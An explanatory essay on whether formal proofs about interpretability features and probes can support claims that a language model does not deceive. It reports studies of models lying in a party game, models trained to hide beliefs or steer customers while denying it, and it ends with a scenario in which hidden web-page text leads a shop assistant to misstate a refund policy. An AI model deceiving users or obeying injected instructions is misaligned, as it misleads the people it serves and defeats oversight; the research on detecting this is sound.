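Zhang and colleagues certified which token an attention head in GPT-2 attends to most. They did not certify that the head detects repeated words, because that description came from earlier researchers and plays no part in the mathematics. Properties that name a feature have the same gap. Suppose someone proves that a "medical advice" feature stays weak for every prompt x in a domain D:

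for all x in D: F(x) < 0.2, where F(x) = f(w · h(x) + b)

Here h(x) is the list of activations at one place in the model, and w, b and f come from a sparse autoencoder. The proof uses only these numbers. If the feature actually responds to the names of drugs, the theorem is still true but is about the wrong thing, which is a specification error.

As Ladner and Althoff explain in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), feature labels usually come from another language model, which summarises the texts that activate the feature. A label is therefore a guess, based on a sample, about which texts activate the feature in general.

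### What gives a feature its meaning

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, take up an old question from the philosophy of mind: when does a state inside a system represent something? They use three conditions. For a state R to represent a property P,

- R must carry information about P,
- the system must use that information to do its task, and
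- it must be possible for R to be wrong about P.

The last condition rules out defining "medical advice" as whatever activates F. That definition would make the label correct automatically, but a theorem about F would then establish nothing about medical advice in the ordinary sense.

Activations may contain information that the rest of the model doesn't use, so researchers use ablation and patching to check that a feature affects the output. But a state can affect the output without carrying the information in its label. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that was answering two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for reworded and new questions. However, the neurons'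 activations were nearly the same for every question, and replacing them with values from other questions barely changed the preference. The preference depends on the signal from these neurons, but Yavuz found no evidence that the signal carries information about any particular capital. A researcher who saw only the ablation results might well have labelled these the neurons that store the capital.

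### Features that change with the wording

If a feature detects a topic, it should stay active when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning. Ladner and Althoff tested this on nine replacement networks for models from five families. They reworded sentences to different degrees, from swapping one word for a synonym to having a language model rewrite the whole sentence, and compared the 20 most active features before and after. Their measure is the Jaccard index, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. If the lists share k features,

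J = k / (40 − k)

so 10 shared features give an index of about 0.33.

| Model | Replacement network | One synonym: worst layer | One synonym: average layer | Full rewrite: worst layer | Full rewrite: average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | transcoder | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
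| Gemma 2 2B | transcoder | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | transcoder | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | transcoder | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

In the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoder, only about 2 of the 20 features remain after a full rewrite. The transcoder for the same model keeps about 11 in its worst layer. The drops of 73% and 95% that Ladner and Althoff highlight come from the autoencoder, which is the least stable of the nine networks.

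A typical rewording probably changes the features less than the table suggests. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff recorded the model's activations on all the reworded versions, took the smallest box that contains them, and searched it for the point with the least overlap. Most points in the box are combinations of activations that no actual sentence produces. However, the search can miss the point with the least overlap, so the true minimum within the box may be lower than the value it found.

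The model may also be partly responsible. GPT-2 itself changes its next-word prediction for 21% of the single-synonym rewordings, and a faithful replacement network should reflect that.

### Certifying the replacement network

A high overlap is no guarantee of anything by itself. Ladner and Althoff imagine a replacement network in which the same "safe" features are always on, whatever the model is doing. Its overlap is a perfect 1, and a reviewer who reads its features learns nothing. They therefore also require the replacement network to stay close to the model. Let H be the box of activations around a sentence. An autoencoder (SAE) is δ-equivalent to the model on H if

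for all h in H: ‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ

and a transcoder (TC) is δ-equivalent if

for all h in H: ‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖∞ ≤ δ

‖ ‖∞ is the largest absolute value in a list, so no number in the output may be off by more than δ anywhere in the box. A verifier looks for the smallest δ it can prove, and a search for points with large errors gives a lower bound on δ. Ladner and Althoff call the network faithful if δ is "sufficiently small", but set no threshold.

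For the autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, the typical proved bound on δ was below 1, which is about as much as the model's own activations change when the input is reworded. The bounds were much larger for later layers. The errors found by search grew too, so loose bounds cannot fully explain the increase. Transcoders, which have a harder task, generally had larger gaps than autoencoders.

Ladner and Althoff then trained the layer-6 autoencoder further, with a penalty on the size of the set of errors that the verifier could not rule out. The median proved limit fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14, which makes the network easier to read.

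Even after the improvement, the median limit was about 50. The limit was at least 25 for all 200 test sentences, yet no activation in any of the boxes was more than 8 from its box's centre. A replacement network that ignored its input and always returned the centre of one sentence's box would therefore have a lower certified limit for that sentence. It would be useless for other sentences, but the definition applies to one box at a time. So at these values of δ, the certificate does not rule out the kind of network that Ladner and Althoff wanted it to rule out.

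Whether the training helps also depends on the size of the box. When Ladner and Althoff gave every sentence a box extending 0.1 in each direction, training lowered the median limit from 320 to 95. With boxes extending 0.01, it raised the limit from 11 to 30, probably because the retrained network is less accurate on ordinary activations.

The same calculations guarantee that a feature stays among the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value in the box. Only 2 to 3 of the original 20 features meet this condition, even after the special training. This count may be too low, because it allows every other feature to reach its highest value at once. If a property names one of the other 17 or 18 features, the calculations don't guarantee that the feature stays among the top 20 when the wording changes.

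Each certificate also covers only one layer. The box at each layer comes from recorded activations, and nobody has proved that the earlier layers keep every reworded input inside it. Ladner and Althoff want to chain the layers by proving that each layer's outputs fall within the next layer's box. For layer 6 of GPT-2, the box they used is about five times too small for this.

Even a δ of zero would not show what the features mean, because swapping the labels of two features changes no numbers in the network. Ladner and Althoff add that a faithful replacement network may lack a feature for something the model represents. They cite other researchers' findings that autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn different features, and that automatic scoring rates labels about as highly for models with random weights as for trained ones.

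### When the map does the work

Causal abstraction looks like a firmer basis for a label, because it requires interventions on the network and on a proposed algorithm to have matching effects. But researchers choose the map that translates between the two. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with the task of deciding whether two pairs of shapes are both matching or both mismatched. The obvious algorithm has three steps:

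- p = 1 if the first pair matches, otherwise 0
- q = 1 if the second pair matches, otherwise 0
- r = 1 if p = q, otherwise 0

A different circuit might compute p and then work out r directly from all four shapes, without comparing the second pair on its own. No part of this circuit corresponds to q. But p and r together determine q, which is 1 exactly when p = r, so a map that includes this small calculation turns the circuit into the obvious algorithm. The interventions also match if researchers may replace the circuit's rules as well as its values. Still, most people would hesitate to say that this circuit represents whether the second pair matches.

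Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove how far this can go. They allow the map to be any reversible function of a layer's activations. Every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network, if five assumptions hold:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
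3. For every possible output, each layer has some state that produces it.
4. The network is large enough to fit the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the map can recover the input from the activations, run the algorithm itself, and store the algorithm's variables as its coordinates. When a researcher changes one of these variables, the inverse map produces activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires, so the network is used for little more than looking up outputs.

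Sutter and colleagues tested language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. They compared the models with an algorithm that has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible map, interventions on the models matched the algorithm perfectly even when the models had random weights and could not do the task. By the usual measure, a researcher would conclude that these untrained models contained a "name order" variable.

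One possible remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations of the activations. This excludes the translation in the shapes example, because no linear formula computes whether p = r. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the match under linear maps improved during training roughly in step with the model's performance. They recommend linear maps to researchers who have reason to think the model stores the relevant information linearly. Other researchers have no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so the maps may have learned part of the task themselves.

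Other researchers restrict the maps further. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that cannot increase the magnitude of any activation vector, which prevents them from amplifying a weak signal into a strong one. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even an exact causal match does not show where the network represents each variable unless the map assigns each variable its own block of activations.

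Restrictions can also be too tight. According to Geiger and colleagues, some small recurrent networks store sequences of symbols in a clearly non-linear way, though nobody had yet found a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but draw a different conclusion. They agree that a network implements an algorithm if some map gives full control over it, but they argue that many true claims of this sort explain nothing. They think a good explanation should predict what the network will do on inputs not used to find the map. When Sutter and colleagues tested one of the flexible maps on sentences with new names, the algorithm no longer matched the network. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models handle new versions of a task, such as comparing prices in a different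 currency.

This is a sensible standard for an explanation, but a formal property must be more specific. The claim "There is a map under which the network follows this algorithm" is nearly vacuous if any map is allowed. The specification has to name the map, or at least a narrow class of maps, and whoever writes it has to defend that choice with evidence from outside the proof.

### Several explanations for the same network

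Restricting the maps does not guarantee a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for the team to list the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed the XOR of two input bits. They found 85 circuits within it that each do the task perfectly on their own.

Each circuit also had many readings in terms of logic gates. To see how this happens, suppose that a neuron's activation is the sum of two input bits:

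| Inputs | Activation | Read as OR | Read as AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron computes OR if the dividing line between "off" and "on" lies below 1, and AND if it lies above 1. A reading counts as valid if the later neurons also fit it, and each circuit had 536 valid readings on average. Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that match them under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

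The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks, but no network had exactly one reading. Choosing the simplest reading didn't single one out either.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that having several explanations for a network may not matter if the purpose is to predict or control it, since they can serve equally well. It matters more for a formal property. If the same neuron can be read as an AND feature or an OR feature, then whenever its activation is 1, one of the claims "the AND feature is off" and "the OR feature is off" is true and the other is false.

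It is less clear how serious the problem is in language models. In models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found circuits that differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis and got circuits that were not interchangeable.

Yavuz tested whether different neurons within a single group could have the same effect. The models answered questions with two steps, such as from the Eiffel Tower to France and from France to Paris. Copying in the activations of 12 neurons from a question that asked only for the first step usually made a model prefer the intermediate answer, "France". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. Among the questions where the whole group changed the preference, there were two subsets with no neurons in common that could each change it alone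 in 3 of 10 cases for a Qwen model, 7 of 10 for a Llama model and 7 of 8 for a Gemma model. A property that limits one of these subsets would not limit the other.

### Other ways to give a term a meaning

One alternative is to drop the human label and let the network's own behaviour define the term. Geng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, do this for networks that recognise handwritten digits. For each digit they find a set A of neurons that are usually active and a set D that are usually inactive. Then they ask a verifier to prove, for example:

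for all images x: if every neuron in A is active and every neuron in D is inactive, the network answers "1"

Such patterns cover far more than the usual specifications, which require the right answer for every image close to a training image. Verified patterns covered up to 84% of the test images, while neighbourhoods of training images covered none. In one of Geng and colleagues' examples, the nearest training image differs from a test image by 0.53 in at least one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of 0.2 can make the network misread that training image, so no provable region around it can reach the test image.

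Someone still has to decide how strict a pattern should be. If it includes only neurons that behave the same way for every training image of a zero, 967 of the 980 zeros in the test set fit it, but so do 20 images of other digits. If it also includes neurons that behave the same way for 99% of the training zeros, 775 zeros fit, along with only one image of another digit. At 90%, no images of other digits fit, but only 111 zeros do.

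The theorem is also about the network's answer, not the digit actually written. Geng and colleagues show an image that fits their verified pattern for "1" although its official label is 7. They present it as an example of imperfect data, and they may be right, but the proof doesn't establish whether the label or the network is correct. If a network systematically mistook some sevens for ones, a pattern for "1" built from its activations could include those sevens.

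A second network can provide a definition from outside the one under test. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) proposed this in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. Nobody can write a formula over pixels for "there is a stop sign ahead", so they put a recogniser g into the specification and check the driving network N against it:

for all images x: if g(x) = "stop sign", then N(x) = "brake"

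The bridge premise is now that g recognises stop signs. The property is too weak if g misses a sign, because it then requires nothing of N for that image, and too strong if g reports a sign where there is none. Engineers can measure how often g makes mistakes on photographs, but the formula covers every possible image, including images unlike any in its training data. If g and N were trained on the same data, they may also fail on the same images.

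In *Talking with Verifiers*, Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026) let users state properties in ordinary language. A user might write that a bird classifier should still be right if the beak is hidden. A language model picks out the object ("beak") and the change ("hide"), an object detector locates the beak in a particular photograph, and a program writes a property about those pixels for the verifier to check.

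The language models identified objects and changes correctly in 85% to 100% of cases, but the detector's best single setting found the object in the picture only 55% of the time. At least one setting succeeded in 83% of cases, but someone would have to know which one to use in each case. When the detector marks a wing instead of the beak, the verifier may prove a true theorem about the wrong part of the bird. With a table of credit applications, the system found the right item every time because a feature such as "age" is the name of a column.

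Elboher and colleagues therefore show the user the marked region before verification starts, and the system returns "unknown" if the user rejects it. This works because people can see whether a box contains a beak. A user asked to approve a direction in a language model's activations could judge it only by its label, some of the texts that activate it, and the results of interventions.

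## How can a specification be tested before anyone relies on it?

Most verification projects check a specification by having people read it. Goldweber and colleagues report that developers defend this practice by arguing that a specification is much shorter than the program and its proof. Readers can still miss errors in a short specification.

### How well people judge a formula by reading it

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), a study from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, tested 62 people on a simple game of capture the flag. The blue team must fetch a flag on a small grid and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never move. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with a formula in signal temporal logic, a language for stating what must be true at what times. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfies the formula wins the game, some such plan loses it, or no plan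 can satisfy the formula.

On average, participants got 45% right, when guessing would have given 33%. They were usually right about the good formulas, but wrong more often than right about formulas that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped once they found one winning plan, instead of considering every plan. If reviewers of real specifications do the same, they will tend to approve the ones that are too weak.

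Translating the formula into English or drawing it as a decision tree made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English. People who knew more about formal methods scored somewhat better, but the 13 most familiar with the subject were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. All the participants were new to this task, so professional reviewers may do better, but the formulas had only 17 to 49 symbols, and most real specifications are longer. Siu and colleagues also found 25 papers that call such specifications easy for people to interpret, none of which had tested the claim on people.

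One suggestion is to show people examples alongside the formula. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool that takes a user's formula for a dangerous traffic situation and generates a course of events that satisfies it. If the events are not what the user had in mind, the formula is wrong. The researchers found the tool useful for correcting their own formulas, even though they had backgrounds in logic.

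### Testing the specification with IronSpec

IronSpec, which Goldweber and colleagues built for the programming language Dafny, combines three methods.

The simplest test is a sanity check, which looks only at the inputs and outputs a specification mentions. IronSpec gives a severe warning if the guarantees ignore the input or leave the whole output unconstrained. For a sorting program, the specification "the output is in ascending order" gets a severe warning because it never mentions the list to be sorted. If the guarantees cover only part of the output, the warning is milder. The check needs no proof or finished program.

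This was enough to lead the researchers to five errors in three real systems. Two were in an Amazon encryption library. Its Encrypt function returns a record with several fields, and the specification constrained only some of them. A version of Encrypt that returned a single zero byte, whatever the message, would have passed verification. The specification of Decrypt had the same weakness. The real functions appeared to work correctly, so no user would have noticed the errors.

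The second method is to write small proofs about concrete cases. The tester chooses an input and an output and tries to prove that the specification accepts or rejects the pair. For the sorting program, the pair might be

input = [42, 1, 500], output = [42, 500]

The output is missing the 1, so a good specification should reject it. The tester tries to prove that the weak specification rejects the pair, but the proof fails. That could just mean that the prover needs help, so the tester next tries to prove that the specification accepts the pair. This proof succeeds and confirms the error. Goldweber and colleagues wrote 70 of these small proofs for five practice specifications, and the prover completed 49 without help.

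Small proofs also exposed three errors in the specification of QBFT, a protocol that lets a group of computers agree on the next block of a blockchain even if some of them are malicious. QBFT's safety theorem relies on a model of what a malicious computer can do. The model wrongly prevented a malicious computer from passing on other computers' signatures unless they had arrived in certain types of message. It also wrongly allowed a malicious computer to use honest computers' signatures that it had never received. The third error was a vague description of one function, which let even honest computers send signatures they should not have had.

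The safety proof passed because these errors cancelled out. When Goldweber and colleagues corrected only the first one, the proof failed, and they found a concrete case in which the modelled system was unsafe.

IronSpec's third method is mutation, which makes one small change to the specification, such as replacing ≤ with <. The tool discards any changed version that is vacuous or no stricter than the original, then runs the existing proof against each remaining version. If the program also meets a stricter version, the original specification allows some behaviour that the program never exhibits. A person must then decide whether that behaviour would be acceptable.

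For the sorting program, one stricter version is

out[*i*] < out[*i* + 1]

A sorting specification that forbids equal neighbours rejects a correct program, because a sorted list such as [2, 2] contains them. It accepts a program that always returns an empty list, which suggests the specification is wrong. But when Goldweber and colleagues combined a weak sorting specification with a correct program, none of IronSpec's 50 changes survived, so the method would not have revealed the error.

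Mutating the specification of daisy-nfsd, a verified file server, revealed a weakness that its developers already knew about. The rules for writing files and reading their attributes would have allowed a server that answered every request with an error, so the code still passed verification when those rules were made stricter.

Goldweber and colleagues tested 14 specifications: six of their own, two from other researchers that contained deliberate errors, and six from real verified systems. They found ten errors, with at least one in each real system, and the developers confirmed all ten. Of the 61 stricter versions that survived, the researchers judged 13 (21%) to be false alarms. But all 13 were among the 25 survivors from real systems, so the rate to expect in practice is closer to half. Eleven of the false alarms concerned QBFT's model of malicious computers, and these were still useful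 because they made the researchers suspicious of that model.

### Breaking the program on purpose

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) tests a specification by introducing errors into the program while leaving the specification unchanged. If the altered program still passes verification, the specification may be too weak to detect the error. One example in the paper is a program that returns the items two lists have in common. Its specification requires every item in the result to be in both lists, but does not require every shared item to be in the result. If someone deletes the lines that add items to the result, the program always returns an empty list and still passes.

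Amaral and colleagues' tool makes 40 kinds of change to programs. Thirty come from tools for other programming languages, and the researchers derived the other ten from bug fixes in public Dafny projects. The tool produced 118,458 altered versions of 794 programs. On average, a program's specification caught 82% of the alterations.

The uncaught alterations are harder to interpret. Amaral and colleagues spent eight hours checking 284 of them by hand:

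- 77 pointed to weak specifications, of which there were five.
- 157 had no effect on what the program does.
- 50 were inconclusive.

More than half were therefore false alarms. Language models had written four of the five programs with weak specifications. The fifth inserts a value into a search tree, and its specification requires a valid tree but does not require the new value to be in it.

Many changes to a program don't affect its behaviour, and no tool can recognise all of them. IronSpec has less trouble with this because it can often compare two specifications using logic alone and discard the weaker one. Both tools, like a refinement proof, can miss a mistake that the program and the specification share.

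### The same tests for a claim about deception

Suppose that a team proves the following about a language model:

for all x in D: F(x) < t

This theorem has the same form as the "medical advice" property, but with a feature labelled "deception" and a threshold t. The team wants to conclude that the model does not deceive anyone on D. The theorem is invented, but researchers have run experiments close to each of the tests it needs.

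| Question | Counterpart in software | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Would deception pay anywhere in D? | Checking for vacuity | No prompt gives the model a reason to deceive |
| What happens with an untrained network or a different label? | Trying a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty list | The evidence looks just as good |
| Does the property fail for a model trained to deceive? | Damaging the program | The property still holds |
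| Does a stricter threshold hold as well? | Making the specification stricter | It does, and nobody can justify t |
| Would a second team write the same formula? | Comparing independent specifications | The two formulas disagree about some prompts |

### A domain where lying pays

If the domain D contains only requests for recipes, lying would not help the model with any of them, so the theorem is nearly vacuous, like the properties that passed IBM's checks only because no request ever arrived. A useful domain has to include prompts where lying would help the model do what it was asked to do.

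In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) built such a prompt from a party game with secret teams. The model joins in the sixth round as the hidden leader of the fascist team, and the other players demand to know which team it is on. If it answers honestly, it will probably lose. All 38 models they tested lied at least once.

They then looked at autoencoder features in one of Google's Gemma models. Features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies. Only one of the features they expected to be active, labelled "secrecy in interactions", reliably was. The invented theorem could therefore be true on a domain that contains many lies. A feature that is never active would satisfy the theorem on any domain. This is the reverse of the case Ladner and Althoff imagined, in which "safe" features are always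 active.

DeLeeuw and colleagues also turned deception features in Llama 3.3 70B fully down, and in some cases up, but the model kept lying. Turning down a feature labelled "bananas" did stop it from mentioning bananas, so the technique itself worked.

These results are preliminary, with 2 to 30 trials per model. Bluffing is also part of this kind of game, so a feature that responds to fraud but not to play might be correctly inactive. Even so, a team that wants to rely on the theorem should first measure its feature on prompts where the model is known to lie.

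### Random networks and borrowed labels

Comparing the evidence for the label in the trained model with the evidence in an untrained one is more informative than checking whether the property holds in the untrained one. It would be unsurprising if the property held there, because an untrained network produces gibberish and does not deceive anyone.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues made this comparison for Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They replaced the trained weights with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. They then scored the features' automatic labels in a standard way, by having a language model use each label to judge whether highlighted words in a text activate the feature.

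In the largest model, feature labels scored about as well with random weights as with trained ones. Features from random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, which probably makes them easy to label, while features from later layers of the trained model responded to a wider range of words. A feature that responds only to the word "lie" could therefore get a good score with the label "deception".

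In another control, Heap and colleagues gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared, so no label could fit consistently, and scores fell almost to chance. The scoring method can detect a label that has nothing to do with the feature, but it does not distinguish an abstract concept from a superficial pattern.

Autoencoders can also look successful when they have learned very little. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of an autoencoder at random values, or kept its feature directions close to random starting points. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for label quality, against 0.90 for normal ones. They also did about as well when researchers used their features to detect known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) or to edit a model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72).

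Korznikov and colleagues then made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, three of four standard autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the 3,200 features. The fourth recovered 43%. All four still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, which many researchers would have taken as a sign of success.

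Shuffling the labels leaves the invented theorem unchanged, but the team can try to prove the same theorem for features with other labels. It will often succeed, because an autoencoder keeps almost all its features at zero. In one of Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders, about 160 of 73,728 features are active at any one position in a text:

160 / 73,728 ≈ 0.2%

The average feature is therefore zero 99.8% of the time. If the theorem also holds for "bananas" and most other labels, the fact that it holds for "deception" is weak evidence of honesty.

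### Models trained to deceive

The counterpart of a deliberately damaged program is a model that researchers have trained to hide something, and the property should fail for such a model. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the AI Security Institute, a British government body, trained 13 such models from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters each. One treats every user as a woman. It uses the feminine "allée" when it translates "I went to the bakery" into French, but if the user asks, it denies knowing their gender. It writes in its reasoning that it does know and should deny it.

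Cooney and colleagues used these models to test probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations, in this case to separate lies from honest answers. The simplest probe is a direction with a threshold, so "the probe stays below t" is the same kind of property as the invented one. Cooney and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies the probe flags and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag. Guessing would score 0.5.

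A well-known probe from the research group Apollo scored 0.85 on models told to lie in the prompt, but 0.52 on the models trained to lie. A new probe, which reads the activations as the model answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples in which the reasoning reveals the hidden belief.

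Training was not the only reason for these drops. The Apollo probe also did no better than chance on an ordinary model prompted to hide the user's gender, so it had never worked for this kind of lie. The new probe scored 0.85 on that model, so training probably did cause its drop.

Newer results are more encouraging. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes in scenarios where a model can sabotage its task. Most probes had an AUROC above 0.90 for the largest models. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad example scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

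*Telling FIBS* also includes a model that would be ideal for testing the invented property. If the prompt marks the user as a business customer who asks about renting graphics processors, the model steers them towards a fictional company and denies doing so. With other users, it behaves like the original model. A good property should fail for the business customer prompts and hold for the others.

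It is hard to be sure that a trained model is lying. Cooney and colleagues count a false statement as a lie only if the model believes it to be false. A model that has only learned to produce a denial is therefore not lying, and a deception feature should stay inactive. They reviewed seven earlier families of models trained to hide something and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Proving that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection, so the test can include only lies that some other method can already expose. Nobody had trained these 13 models to evade the probes, so the results do not show how well a property would hold up against a model that had learned to evade them.

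### Moving the threshold

On the trained models, the Apollo probe had an AUROC of 0.75 but a balanced accuracy of 0.52. It often ranked lies above honest answers, but the threshold was in the wrong place to separate them. A high AUROC is not enough to support a property that depends on a particular threshold t.

For the invented theorem, IronSpec's idea of a stricter specification means lowering t. Suppose t is 0.2 and the team finds that F(x) < 0.05 also holds on all of D. The original theorem then allows activations between 0.05 and 0.2 that never occur on D. The team should look for prompts outside D that produce such values and read the model's answers. If any of those answers are lies, t is too high. If the property holds for every positive t, the feature is never active on D, and the team needs to check whether anything in D could activate it.

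A small change in how a threshold is set can greatly change a probe's measured performance. The original report on the Apollo probe stated that it caught at least 96% of lies, with false alarms on 1% of ordinary answers. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe from its description, but could match this result only by copying a discrepancy between the published code and that description. The description based the threshold on the average score of each answer, but the code used the scores of individual tokens. With the threshold set as described, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies in a role-playing test, down from 96%.

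### Two teams, one claim

Of the published work, this replication comes closest to two teams formalising the same claim, and the teams had a detailed written method to follow. Their formalisations would probably differ much more if they had only the sentence "the model does not deceive" to work from.

Teams might not agree on what to count. Cooney and colleagues require belief, but DeLeeuw and colleagues' definition leaves it out and includes answers that fail to acknowledge uncertainty. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) first restricts its experiments to fabrication, then tests fabrication, omission and exaggeration separately. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for separate probes aimed at particular kinds of deception. A model that leaves out an important fact might therefore violate one team's property and satisfy another's.

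The wording of the follow-up question can also affect a probe's score. Cooney and colleagues trained three versions of their new probe that differed only in whether this question asked if the model had lied, been honest or given a truthful answer. The median scores across all the models were 0.82, 0.79 and 0.79, but for DeepSeek-V3.2 they were 0.87, 0.73 and 0.78.

A proper test would give two teams the same sentence and have each choose F, D and t independently. The teams could then search for prompts on which their properties give different answers and discuss which answer they had meant.

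### What no test can settle

Each of these methods ends with a person judging whether an example is acceptable. Developers cannot replace that judgment with a formal statement of their intentions, because the statement would be another specification that needs testing.

Test cases with known answers are easy to find for sorting, since everyone agrees that [42, 500] is the wrong answer for [42, 1, 500]. They are harder to find for deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have the examples they need, ones they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

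Cooney and colleagues found this problem in an existing dataset. The dataset counts a model as lying if it answers a multiple-choice question correctly when the wording is harmless but incorrectly when the wording suggests a harmful purpose. They had a language model check the official answers, and it disagreed with 34% of those in the examples marked as lies, so some of the "lies" may have been correct answers.

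## When would a proved property of a model's internals support an alignment claim?

Suppose the team's property passes all of those tests. The team has proved that the feature labelled "deception" stays below t for every prompt in D, and now wants to announce that the model will not deceive its users. That claim also depends on several premises that nobody has proved.

### The argument, premise by premise

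1. The team has proved of a network M that F(x) < t for every x in D.
2. M is the deployed model.
3. D contains every input that the deployed model will process.
4. Whenever M deceives someone through the mechanism that F belongs to, F(x) is at least t.
5. M has no other way of deceiving anyone.
6. Therefore, the deployed model will not deceive its users.

The argument is valid. If the deployed model deceived a user on some input x, then x would be in D (premise 3) and M would behave the same way (premise 2). The deception would run through F's mechanism (premise 5), so F(x) would be at least t (premise 4), which contradicts premise 1. A proof assistant could check this reasoning, just as it could check the turnstile argument. But only premise 1 is a theorem. The other four are bridge premises, and the team needs some other kind of evidence for each.

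Premise 2 can easily fail because companies compress a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, or train it a little more after testing, and either change can alter the activations that a text produces. A digital fingerprint can confirm that the weights are unchanged, but not that the deployed hardware rounds numbers as assumed in the proof.

The team could try to satisfy premise 3 by letting D be every text of up to 1,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ such texts, while the largest proof about a circuit in a model the size of GPT-2 covers 1,280 prompts. A statistical version of the premise is easier to defend but guarantees much less. If D contains 99.9% of a service's conversations and the service handles a million a day, the theorem leaves out 1,000 of them each day, and people who want the model to misbehave will look for them.

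Premise 4 requires only that F exceed the threshold whenever the model lies. F may also respond to novels about con artists. That makes premise 1 harder to prove, because innocent prompts can then exceed the threshold, but it doesn't weaken the conclusion. The danger is a lie that leaves F low, which could happen because the label was wrong from the start or because a reworded lie activates different features.

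Premise 5 is about everything in the network apart from F. If researchers delete a component and the behaviour continues, they know that another route can produce it. If the behaviour stops, they know only that no other route produced it on the inputs they tried.

If premise 2 or 3 is false, that is an assumption error. If premise 4 or 5 is false, the stated property is about the wrong thing or too weak, so the error is in the specification. The doubts also add up. A team that is 95% sure of each of these four bridge premises may, in the worst case, be only 80% sure that all four are true, and the certainty of the theorem does not raise that figure.

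A safety requirement can be easier to define in terms of a model's internals than in terms of its effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on countless facts about the world, so a formal definition would need a very detailed model of the world. The alternative is to require that the chatbot never give advice that it believes to be harmful, but then someone needs a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs. The paper notes that a rule against lying raises the same difficulty.

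### Two deployments that go wrong

A shop deploys an assistant to answer customers' questions. The team has proved its property for this exact model and for every question of up to 30 tokens, and F does rise whenever the model lies. The shop later adds a search tool, so the assistant reads web pages along with the question. One page contains hidden text instructing it to tell customers that the refund period has ended. The assistant can also see the shop's policy, which gives customers another week, but it repeats the false claim, and F goes far above t.

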